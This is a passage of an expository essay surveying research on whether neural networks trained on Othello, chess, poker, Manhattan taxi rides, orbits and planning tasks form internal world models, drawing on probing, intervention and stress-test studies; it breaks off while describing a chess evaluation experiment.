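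Their probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which compute only weighted sums, were wrong on more than 20% of squares at every layer, only a little better than on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer were wrong on 1.7% of squares at the model's best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. On the championship version, the best error rate for these probes was 9.4%.

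Mitchell was unimpressed by this at first. As she explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, a nonlinear probe is powerful enough to decode the sequence of moves and compute the board from it. The comparison with an untrained network doesn't fully answer her objection, since training might only have made the moves easier to decode.

The interventions are stronger evidence. Li and colleagues took 1,000 positions and changed the stored content of one square in each. Because their probe was nonlinear, they adjusted the activations in small steps, rather than adding a vector, until the probe's output matched the new content. They repeated this at each later layer, because later layers partly undid the change. If the edited board had n legal moves, they took the network's top n predictions and counted as errors the legal moves missing from them and the illegal moves included. In the D4 example,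 the edited board has six legal moves. If the edit had no effect, the network's top six would be C2 to C6 and one other square, which makes two errors if the other square is D2 or D6 and four if it isn't.

The edited network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions when scored against the edited boards. Another 1,000 cases used edited boards that no legal game could produce, so a list of memorised games would not help with them. In those cases, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

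The same method shows which squares matter for a move. Li and colleagues changed the squares one at a time and measured how far the probability of the predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, almost the only discs that mattered were those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about which moves are good.

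### "Mine" and "yours"

The failure of linear probes was odd if the network represented the board and used it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Li and colleagues had trained the probes to detect whether a disc was black or white, while the network stores whether it belongs to the player to move. This is simpler for the network because Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves, and the rules are the same for both once the colours are swapped. A white disc that stays where it is is therefore "yours" on Black's turn and "mine" on White's. A linear probe for "white" fails because the stored value reverses with every move.

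Linear probes were right about 99.6% of squares at the best layer with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", up from 75% with the colour labels. Nanda and colleagues could also intervene more simply, by adding a vector to the activations, as in the D4 example. This left 0.10 errors per position when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they erased a disc, compared with about 2.7 without an edit. These results changed Mitchell's mind about the evidence, and she reports that she and her collaborators tried and failed to disprove them.

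Linear probes also make it easier to trace where information comes from. Attention heads are the parts of the network that carry information from earlier moves to later ones. In the first layer, they pass on which squares players have already used, and right after this step a probe can tell filled squares from empty ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's.

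Nanda and colleagues also found that the network represents which discs the last move flipped. When they removed this information for one disc, the network mostly predicted moves that would be legal if that disc had not flipped. Measured against those moves, it made 0.49 errors per position, compared with 1.69 without the edit. So the network has information about both the state and how the last move changed it, which is part of what a transition function provides.

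From about move 30, the correct legal moves sometimes appear at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this becomes more common towards the end of the game, when the probes also become less accurate. So the network may not always work out the whole board before the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has shortcuts for late positions, where most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. But it still uses the board, because edits after move 30 worked, leaving 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without them.

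### Other networks, chess and poker

Later researchers asked whether these results depended on one small network and one game. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello records: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, every model's preferred next move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. After training on 2,000 games, the error rates ranged from about 34% to 77%, so 2,000 games were far too few for these models to learn the rules from records alone.

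Yuan and Søgaard trained each model twice, once from scratch and once after pretraining on ordinary text. Pretraining often made the results worse. After 2,000 random games, GPT-2 made illegal moves 49% of the time when trained from scratch and 74% of the time with pretraining. Mistral was an exception, with a rate of 48% from scratch and 34% with pretraining.

Yuan and Søgaard also had the models produce two moves in a row. Even with the full training set, error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. They attribute this to the longer-term planning that two moves require, but playing two legal moves requires no strategy. Adding up the errors on each move doesn't explain the rise either, since two moves with an error rate of 0.1% each would give only about 0.2%. The models seem less reliable when they continue from a move of their own, and it isn't clear why.

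Probes can pick up accidental correlations, so Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models with each other. They looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, a method researchers also use to match the vocabularies of two languages without a dictionary. They report up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding and conclude that the models learned the layout of the board. However, agreement between models is weaker evidence than a successful edit, because two models that had only stored the list of moves might also agree.

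In 2021, before Othello-GPT, Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on records of chess games. According to Li and colleagues, it predicted legal moves with high accuracy, and its predictions suggested that it was tracking the board. If the records give each move as a starting square and a destination, one can test this using only the model's predictions. For example, if a knight is on f3, a model that tracks the board should follow the starting square f3 with a destination a knight can reach, rather than one a bishop could. Toshniwal and colleagues did not examine the model's internal representation.

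*Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) reports Karvonen's 2024 finding that a language model trained on chess games developed a representation of the board and estimated how skilled the players were. Skill helps predict moves because a weak player is more likely to blunder. Next-token prediction had therefore taught the network about the players as well as the board. Kamel and colleagues also describe work on chess by Mei and colleagues (2025), in which linear probes could read the pieces from a model's activations, and editing those activations changed the predicted moves in the expected way.

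In chess and Othello, the moves so far determine the position completely. In poker they don't, because players can't see each other's cards. A good prediction then has to weigh the possibilities. If $h$ is everything the player has seen and $z$ stands for the hidden cards, the probability of the next event $x$ is

$$p(x \mid h) = \sum_z p(x \mid z, h)\,p(z \mid h)$$

Suppose an opponent has a strong hand with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.3, and raises 80% of the time with a strong hand and 20% of the time with a weak one. The probability of a raise is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.62. To predict raises well, a network needs something equivalent to the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, which Kamel and colleagues call a belief state.

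Researchers trained a GPT-2-type network on more than two million computer-generated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em. A linear probe of the network correctly identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind, about 80% of the time, and a nonlinear probe did so about 98% of the time. The network was also probed for the player's chance of winning with the opponents' cards hidden. These estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with simulated chances, which means they accounted for about a third of the variation.

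This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Othello. The cards in the network's input determine the rank, so the nonlinear probe may have computed it from them. Kamel and colleagues report neither interventions nor a comparison with an untrained network. Their result suggests that the network has some information about who is likely to win, but doesn't show that it uses that information or tracks which cards the opponents might hold.

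None of this shows that GPT or Gemini keeps track of a board. Every network in these experiments, including the larger models that Yuan and Søgaard used, had trained on large numbers of game records, so tracking the board would help its predictions far more than it would help a general-purpose language model's. Researchers have found representations of the world in models trained on ordinary text. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), cited by Kamel and colleagues, used linear probes to read off the locations of cities and the dates of historical figures. Unlike these facts, a chess position changes with every move. The models trained on game records show that next-token prediction can produce a representation that keeps up with such changes, at least when the training data consists of games.

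### One general rule or many local ones

A person who knows Othello can state in one sentence which discs a move turns over, and can apply that rule anywhere on the board. In 2024, students in a training programme that Nanda had set up looked for such a general rule in Othello-GPT and instead found many narrow ones. In one that Mitchell describes, a neuron (a single unit that responds more or less strongly to its input) pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if the last move was A4 and there are discs on both B4 and C4. The neuron's response doesn't depend on the colours of those discs, so it is sometimes wrong. The network still gets the right answer nearly every time because many other rules push it in other directions.

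Mitchell compares a collection of local rules to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' motions fairly well by adding circles to circles. She thinks that such a collection isn't an abstract model of the game, because it couldn't be adapted to a ten-by-ten board, and that it may fail in sufficiently unusual positions.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how well local rules predict each neuron's activity. They used decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. Trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. A typical rule is that one square is empty, the next one along a diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the one after that holds the player's own disc, which makes the empty square a legal move.

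Singh and colleagues then tested whether the network relies on these neurons. For each playable square, they chose two patterns that would make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row, and switched off the neurons for the first. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where the first pattern made it legal. In positions where only the second pattern did, the figure was 0.76%. So the neurons have the effect their rules describe, but the network doesn't need them in most positions. Singh and colleagues conclude that they missed other mechanisms. They also cite Maar (2025), who found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next across the whole board and don't fit the description of local rules.

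The objection is right about much of how Othello-GPT works, but it doesn't show that the network lacks a representation of the board. The local rules describe how the network computes the board and the legal moves. Probes and interventions show that it represents the board it has computed and uses that representation to work out the legal moves. A program with separate instructions for every square would be clumsy but would still keep track of the position. Stockfish, which stores the board explicitly, also couldn't play on a ten-by-ten board without new code.

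Local rules can identify legal moves exactly. A move is legal if at least one line runs from an empty square over opposing discs to one of the player's own discs. The board has only about a thousand such lines, so a network could check them all. The neurons that Singh and colleagues found do roughly this. The rules that are sometimes wrong, such as the one for A4, belong to the earlier step, in which the network determines who owns each disc.

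Errors in that step may accumulate as the game goes on. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured how much probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves over 1,000 games. The total is low early in the game but rises to 7.1% at move 58. This is consistent with the 0.01% error rate that Li and colleagues found, since they counted only the network's first choice. A program that draws moves at random according to the network's probabilities would play an illegal move about once in 14 tries at move 58.

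Cao and colleagues also fed the network three kinds of illegal moves to see whether its activations reflected their illegality: moves to filled squares, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and the three kinds from each other. They then tried to detect illegal moves without training on labelled examples, by measuring how far the activations shift from one move to the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, this method gave the illegal one the higher score 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure rose to about 75% when they compared the activations after another network had broken them down into simpler components. These results only show a correlation, and Cao and colleagues leave it to later work to test by intervention whether the network uses its information about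 legality.

### What a fixed number of layers can do

The network's design may help explain why it uses so many local rules. A chess program updates its board after each move by applying the transition function to the previous position. Othello-GPT can't do this for a whole game. When it processes move 20, its sixth layer can use the fifth layer's output for moves 1 to 19, but not the output of the sixth or any later layer for those moves. Each successive board update therefore takes at least one layer. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board move by move through a full game would take about 60 layers. Othello-GPT has eight, so it has to combine the effects of many moves at once.

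How much a network can combine in this way depends on the task. Suppose each step flips a light switch. The network can count the flips and check whether the number is odd, without following the steps in order. Keeping track of shuffled cups is harder. Five cups stand in the order A B C D E, and somebody swaps the first and second, then the second and third, then the first and second again:

| Swap | Order afterwards |
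|---|---|
| first and second | B A C D E |
| second and third | B C A D E |
| first and second | C B A D E |

If the same person makes the second swap first, the cups end up in the order A C B D E, so counting how often each swap occurred isn't enough.

A network could still be faster than going through the swaps one by one. Any two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement, and so do any two rearrangements, so the network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes six rounds for 60 swaps and ten for 1,000. If each round takes a layer, an eight-layer network can handle up to 256 swaps, but any fixed number of layers limits how long a sequence this method can handle.

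Nobody has found a way for a language model with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision to track five cups exactly through arbitrarily many swaps in a single run. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, which roughly covers what circuits can compute when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. (With four objects or fewer there are shortcuts.) Such a language model falls within a class called TC⁰, in which the depth stays fixed. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved, no amount of training would let the model track the cups this way.

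The limit goes away if the model writes down intermediate steps. If it writes the order of the cups after every swap, as in the table, each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap. Each line is the same small task, and the total computation grows with the length of the text. A language model that writes out the position after every chess move in its chain of thought can update the board move by move, as a chess program does.

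This limit applies to sequences of unlimited length, so it doesn't explain most of the mistakes that critics point to. The model that Kreinin tried lost track of a chess game by move 9, when the two players had made fewer than 20 moves between them. Combining 20 moves in pairs takes five rounds, and large language models have dozens of layers. The model had probably not learned to track the board well enough, although its design would have allowed it to.

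Written steps don't guarantee a correct result either, because an error in one update carries over into all the following ones. If the model updates the board correctly 99.9% of the time, it gets through 60 moves without an error in about 94% of games. At 99%, that falls to about 55%.

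## Whether the learned rules hold in unusual situations

Othello-GPT's preferred move was illegal in only 0.01% of the positions that Li and colleagues tested. This doesn't prove that the network has learned the rules, because the test games were much like the training games, and a network can often pick a legal move while knowing little about the state. Several groups have since devised harder tests. The networks do much worse on them, although a reanalysis from September 2026 has partly overturned the best-known result.

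### What a legal next move shows

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the grid is full. The only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, still makes legal moves in more than 99% of states.

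Suppose that in one chess game White's king has never moved, while in another it has moved and come back. The pieces stand on the same squares, but White has lost the right to castle in the second game. As long as a bishop and a knight stand between the king and the rook, the legal moves are the same in both games, so a network that has lost track of castling rights makes no visible mistake. The mistake can appear only after the bishop and knight have left. A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s covers the general case: for any two different states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may be long, and a test of single moves misses any difference that takes longer to appear.

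In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) tested how well GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, tracks chess positions. They gave it the first 5 to 50 moves of Lichess games and asked it to write out the resulting position. They then drew random four-move sequences that were legal in the position it wrote and checked whether they were also legal in the actual position. About 60% of the sequences were legal when GPT-4o had been given the fewest moves, and 1.5% when it had been given the most, although its own next moves remained almost always legal. Some of these errors may come from writing out the position rather than from tracking it.

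### Two routes to the same corner

Vafa and colleagues turned the theorem into two tests. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The distinction test checks whether the model distinguishes sequences that lead to different states.

They applied both to language models trained on taxi rides through Manhattan. They encoded the street network as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 connections. Each ride is a line of text with the starting point, the destination, a list of compass directions and an end marker. The models never see a map. The state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination.

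Here is a simplified corner of such a map, with two-way streets. The taxi starts at S and wants to go to D.

```
    .---.---D
    |   |   |
    .---X---.
    |   |   |
    S---.---.
```

It can reach X by driving north and then east, or east and then north. From then on the two rides are in the same state. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the next turn:

| Route so far | North | East | Other |
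|---|---|---|---|
| north, east | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| east, north | 98% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The model's most probable turn is north in both cases, which is legal, so the model passes the usual test. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every step in it a probability above 1%. The model therefore accepts "east, north" after the first route but rejects it after the second, though the taxi is at X both times. This pair of routes scores 0, a pair with no such discrepancy scores 1, and the compression score is the average over many pairs.

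For the distinction test, take one route that ends at X and another that ends one block to the west, at the edge of the map. Driving west is legal only from X. Let $D$ be the set of all continuations that are legal from the first state and illegal from the second, and $B$ the ones among them that become illegal only at their last step. Let $D_m$ and $B_m$ be the same sets according to the model. Then

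$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap D_m|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap D|}{|B_m|}$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the model finds, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

Vafa and colleagues trained models on three kinds of taxi ride: the shortest path, the shortest path after random changes to the street lengths (to imitate traffic), and a random walk.

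| Training rides | Legal next turns | Position read by a probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The models performed their task well. The one trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places. But even the model trained on random walks failed half of the compression tests.

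The shortest-path models have low recall partly because of how the test defines a mistake. A perfect predictor of shortest paths should give a legal turn in the wrong direction almost no probability, and the test counts that turn as one the model treats as illegal. The compression scores are harder to explain this way, because the shortest route from an intersection to the destination is the same however the taxi reached that intersection.

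Vafa and colleagues had each model generate 6,400 rides, then drew the map of streets those rides would require. They added a false street only when real streets couldn't account for a ride. The map for the random-walk model still contained streets that ran in a different direction from their label and streets that would have to pass over others. Random errors don't explain this, because when the researchers inserted them into correct routes at the model's own error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

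They also forced the taxi off its route by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones. With 1% of turns replaced, the shortest-path model completed 69% of its rides legally. With 10% replaced, it completed 8%. The random-walk model completed 97% with half its turns replaced and 74% with three quarters replaced. It completed 51% when three quarters of its turns were replaced with the legal turn it had given the lowest probability.

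The Othello results had the same pattern. Of Li and colleagues' two networks, the one trained on random games did well on both tests, while the one trained on championship games did badly on them and failed as soon as the researchers forced moves on it. In championship games, the order of moves could reveal something about the players, which would be a legitimate reason to predict different continuations from the same board, but that would hardly explain failures on most pairs.

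Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general-purpose models from 2023 and 2024 on puzzles about how three people are seated. Two sets of clues that leave the same arrangements possible should allow the same further clues. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to settle the seating, but its compression score, which measures this consistency, was only 0.21. The other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. Later models, trained to reason at length before answering, may do better.

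### The map inside the taxi model

A model can produce a bad route because its internal map is wrong, or because the map is right but the model tracks its position on it incorrectly. The output looks the same in both cases, so Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the random-walk model.

For each intersection, they averaged the activations at layer 18 over all the moments when the taxi was there, then subtracted the average over all intersections. The result was a list of 1,600 numbers for each intersection. On new rides, they identified the taxi's position by finding the nearest average. For 99.6% of intersections, this was right at least 90% of the time.

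Vafa and colleagues' probe had already read the position well, so the interventions are the more important addition. Suppose the taxi is at X, just south of its destination, and T is the intersection just west of the destination. The right turn is north from X and east from T. Beckmann and colleagues changed the activations $h$ at layer 11 to

$$h' = h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X$$

where $u_T$ and $u_X$ are the codes for the two intersections. If the model uses its encoded position, it should now drive east. In 200 trials of this kind, it made the turn that was right for the new position 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8% of the time when the researchers used the codes of random intersections. Across the whole map, the edit worked in more than half of the trials for 94% of the intersections they could test.

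A map also has to include the streets between intersections. To test whether the model had learned them, Beckmann and colleagues inserted the code for one intersection, gave the model a turn, and checked which intersection's code grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of the streets. The result is less clean than the one for positions, but the experiment comes close to a direct test of a transition function.

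The model also has a signal for the direction from the taxi to its destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they set it to a chosen bearing, the taxi drove that way, with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed it, the share of rides that reached a distant destination fell from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of turns remained legal, so the network's ability to make legal turns is separate from its ability to head toward a destination.

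The model's routes look as if it had no map because its codes for different intersections overlap. The codes for about 4,500 intersections have to share 1,600 dimensions, and most of their variation fits into 244. The average angle between a code and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees, so about two thirds of any signal for one intersection also counts towards the other. If the signal for the true position has a strength of 300, the neighbour's is about 200. Halving the signal shrinks the lead from 100 to 50, so a little noise can put the wrong intersection ahead.

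Many of these mix-ups are harmless. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar codes, so a turn chosen for the wrong intersection is often legal at the right one, and the model can recover its position from its memory of the last few positions. The risk of an illegal move is highest when the taxi has driven a long way and is still far from its destination. Training rides started about 9 moves from their goal, while the rides used to reconstruct the map started about 32 moves away. States at least 60 moves into a ride and 20 from the goal made up 0.1% of states on ordinary rides and 5.4% of states on the long rides, where they accounted for 57% of the illegal moves.

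In this stress test, the model made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides. In the detour test, which forced the model to take the least likely legal turn three quarters of the time, it made an illegal move on 25.6%. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the noise from the position codes just before illegal moves on the long rides, the probability of an illegal move fell by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. This is good evidence that interference between codes causes many of the errors.

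They also reinterpret the compression test. In all 146 pairs they examined, the model had the right intersection after both routes, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures came later, on the long continuations. When they moved the destination farther away and left the two routes unchanged, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. So for this model, a low score mostly reflects the difficulty of long continuations, and the test doesn't show that the model treats one intersection as two.

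The reanalysis refutes the claim that the random-walk model has no coherent map, but the model is still not a reliable navigator. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true position after every move, the share of long rides with an illegal move fell from 8.5% to 2.7%, but the success rate in the detour test rose only from 63% to 72%. Either this repair is too weak or the model also fails for reasons other than losing its position. A conventional navigation program stores its position exactly, however long or unusual the ride. The taxi model can update its record but doesn't keep it stable, and Marcus asks for both.

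The finding also does not extend to the models trained on shortest paths. By the same measure, only 12.7% of intersections could be read reliably from one model and 17.1% from the other, and almost none of their rides passed the detour test. The probe results of 91% and 92% in the table are averages over positions on test rides, so they can be high even if many intersections are hard to identify. Both models do have a goal compass. They seem to encode roughly which way to drive without having learned most of the map, and the original conclusion largely holds for them.

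A larger network doesn't necessarily handle detours better. A much narrower network trained on random walks completed 77.5% of the detour rides. Also training it to predict its own next internal state improved the encoding of streets from 82% to 95%, but raised the share of detour rides completed by only one percentage point.

### Chess games designed to cause an illegal move

The detour test makes rides unusual but doesn't target any particular weakness. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) built opponents designed to make a chess model break the rules. They trained 24 models on records of random games, engine games and human games. The models trained on the most data chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

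The opponent plays White and always moves legally. In its strongest form, it knows the model's probabilities $M$ and chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a\ \text{legal}}\ \max_{b\ \text{illegal}}\ M(b \mid \text{moves so far}, a)$$

For each legal move $a$, the opponent calculates the probability that the model would assign to its most probable illegal reply $b$. The opponent then plays the move for which this probability is highest, so it would choose a move that gives 30% over one that gives 3%. It wins as soon as the model answers with an illegal move.

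The opponent succeeded against every model. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, it succeeded in 97% of games, compared with 67% for an opponent that moved at random. The network trained on 16 million human games from Lichess failed in just under 40% of games, but those games began with ten moves taken from its training data. When Balogh and Jelasity started from 20 random moves instead, the failure rate was 67%, and after 60 random moves it was 86%. The network's apparent command of the rules therefore depended partly on starting from positions that arise when people play to win.

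Under this strict standard, a model is sound only if no legal game leads it to make an illegal move. The results show that these networks don't follow the rules perfectly, but a network that usually tracks the board and sometimes loses track of a piece would produce the same results.

Balogh and Jelasity also observed that many models became extremely unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest training games. They conclude that the models have no abstract picture of the board independent of the game's length. A simpler explanation is that the GPT-2-type networks they used learn a separate marker for each place in the text, and the markers for places beyond the longest training game were never trained. A network could therefore fail there even if it represented the board well.

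Their most important claim concerns whether the network chooses its moves using the board that a probe reads out. If it does, an opponent that makes the probe's board as wrong as possible should often cause illegal moves. Against most models, this opponent caused them less often than the random opponent did. Training the network and the probe together, so that the network had to encode the board, made little difference to how often the network broke the rules. When the opponent did cause an illegal move, the probe usually had the position right, and the move was illegal on its board too. For the networks trained on the most data, only 2% to 19% of these moves would have been legal on the probe's board.

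This is evidence against a close link between the probe's board and the move, but only at the last layer, where Balogh and Jelasity attached their probes. The network has no later layers in which to use the board. The edits to Othello-GPT changed earlier layers and altered its moves as predicted, as did the edits to the taxi model. Balogh and Jelasity made no such edits. Their results fit a network that uses the board in its middle layers to work out its moves and merely carries a copy of the board to the last layer. They also fit the taxi model's behaviour on long rides, where its position was readable 99% of the time even though some of its turns were illegal.

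### Orbits without gravity

Researchers can also test what a network has learned by giving it a new task that depends on the same facts. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict them accurately. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explains the ellipses and also applies to falling apples and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines which kind of knowledge a network acquires from predicting orbits.

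They trained a network of 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, given as lists of positions. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. Then they trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, which according to Newton is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

for masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$. The network did poorly. The researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit its answers, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. Three of the five didn't contain the distance at all. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

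The comparison is a little unfair. The network was given only positions, which reveal almost nothing about a planet's mass because a light planet follows nearly the same orbit as a heavy one. The simulation also left out the planets' pull on each other, so ellipses describe the data completely, and nothing in training favoured Newton's laws over Kepler's. But these limits don't explain formulas that leave out distance, since distance can be calculated from the positions.

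Vafa and colleagues ran a related test on Othello. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained networks on a few examples, and checked whether each network gave the same answer for different move orders that led to the same board. A network already trained on Othello scored 0.70 and one without that training scored 0.71, where 1 is perfect. The Othello-trained network was worse at giving different answers for different boards, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. It tended to treat boards alike if they had the same legal moves. When the researchers trained a network to write out the board, it often got some discs wrong without changing the legal moves.

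These results are compatible with the successful edits to Othello-GPT. The edits show that the network uses its board to find legal moves, and the new test shows that it doesn't readily use that board when trained further on another task. Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping by legal moves in the taxi model, which also had an accurate map, and there the grouping made mix-ups less harmful. So the grouping alone isn't evidence that a map or a board is missing.

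Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the failure with orbits came from the way the network received its data. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. To an untrained network, neighbouring intervals are no more related than distant ones, so it has to learn the layout of space from examples. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had learned this layout only roughly, so that a circular orbit turned into a fuzzy cloud. Because the network couldn't measure distances, it couldn't compute gravity.

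Networks that took coordinates as ordinary numbers, and were trained with noise added to the inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up, predicted orbits better than the networks that used tokens. What they represented depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the dimensions of the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

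Newton's laws explain why two positions are enough. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} - \Delta t^2\,\frac{GM\,r_t}{\lVert r_t\rVert^3}$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the third is the pull of the sun. A network given only $r_t$ and $r_{t-1}$ has to compute something like the third term to predict well, but one given a hundred positions can fit an ellipse and continue it. Fitting an ellipse even gave more accurate predictions, because noise in a single position matters less when there are many.

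The reply shows that this type of network can represent forces, and that the tokens made doing so harder. But Liu and colleagues used a simpler world, in which one planet circles a sun of fixed mass, and they only probed their networks and didn't train them on a new task. So they haven't shown that a network that represents forces would pass the test that the original failed. They suggest that it would also cope better with unfamiliar situations, but they call this speculation.

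### Language models trained to plan

Nearly all these networks learned from only one kind of data. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, instead started from Gemma 2, a general-purpose language model with 9 billion parameters, and trained it further on plans. The tasks included Blocksworld, in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time, and Logistics, in which an aeroplane delivers packages. The resulting models wrote valid plans for about 99% of new problems of the same size as those in training.

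Linear probes could distinguish valid actions from invalid ones almost perfectly from the middle layers on. They were less successful at recovering the state itself. A probe for whether the arm was empty was nearly always right, but the probes for which block was on which, the main fact about any Blocksworld position, did poorly. Emami and colleagues note that in any given pair, one block is rarely on the other, which makes these probes harder to train, so the model may represent the state more completely than the results indicate.

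They also checked whether the models gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one. Models trained on random sequences of actions did so about 81% of the time, and models trained on efficient plans about 9%. As with the taxi, a model trained on efficient plans learns to give useless actions a low probability whether or not they are valid. The probes worked well on both kinds of model, so the 9% figure is a poor measure of whether the model can recognise a valid action.

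The ranking by this test reversed when Emami and colleagues increased the number of blocks from 3–5 to 6–10. The models trained on ordinary random sequences reached none of the goals. Those trained on efficient plans reached 59% of goals with six blocks and 6% with ten. Those trained on random sequences that never returned to an earlier state reached 53% and 0%. The ordinary random sequences were at most five actions long and used their last state as the goal, so the models trained on them, like the taxi model, had little training on distant goals. Varied training data teaches a model which actions are legal but doesn't prepare it for long tasks if all the examples are short.

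Having the model write out the state after every action did not reliably fix the problem. In Logistics, it cut the share of goals reached by the models trained on random sequences from 100% to 5%, although more training data reversed most of this drop.

With six to ten blocks, the probes still separated valid actions from invalid ones, even in the models that reached no goals. Emami and colleagues didn't edit the activations, so we don't know whether those models failed to use the information the probes found or lacked something else that planning requires.

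## Whether a network can judge a position without searching

To plan, a system must also judge which reachable states are worth reaching. A game program does this with its evaluation, and critics say language models have nothing comparable. To test that claim, it helps to know what gives an evaluation its meaning and how much of a program's judgement comes from its network rather than its search.

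### Learning from results

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, played only Go and used the same loss. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* how it learned by playing against itself. After each game, every position gets a label $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training moves the network's estimate $v$ towards $z$ by reducing $(z - v)^2$.

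Suppose the network scored a position at 0.2 and the player to move lost. The squared error is $(-1 - 0.2)^2 = 1.44$. If we treat $v$ as a number that training can change directly, one step of size $\eta$ gives

$$v' = v + 2\eta\,(z - v)$$

With $\eta = 0.05$, the estimate falls from 0.2 to 0.08 and the squared error falls to 1.17. A win from a similar position would raise the estimate. If the player to move wins 70% of such games, the increases and decreases balance on average when the estimate equals the average result, 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. In a real network, each step changes parameters that all positions share, so one result also changes the estimates for similar positions.

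A game program's evaluation $v$ is grounded in the sense that its training label comes from applying the rules to a finished game, and nobody's opinion of the position affects that label. But the program plays these games against itself, so $v$ estimates the result of its own play, which may differ from the result of perfect play. Training also corrects $v$ only in the kinds of position that come up in those games.

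Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves, and even the winners of professional games, better than AlphaGo Zero's network did. AlphaGo Zero still became the stronger player within 24 hours of training. This supports Sutton's distinction between predicting what people do and knowing what works. It also shows that an evaluation learned from results depends on who played the games.

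### Stockfish's scores without Stockfish's search

AlphaGo Zero normally combines its evaluation with a search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network can play chess without one. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single machine about 24 years. They converted each score from centipawns $c$ to a winning chance:

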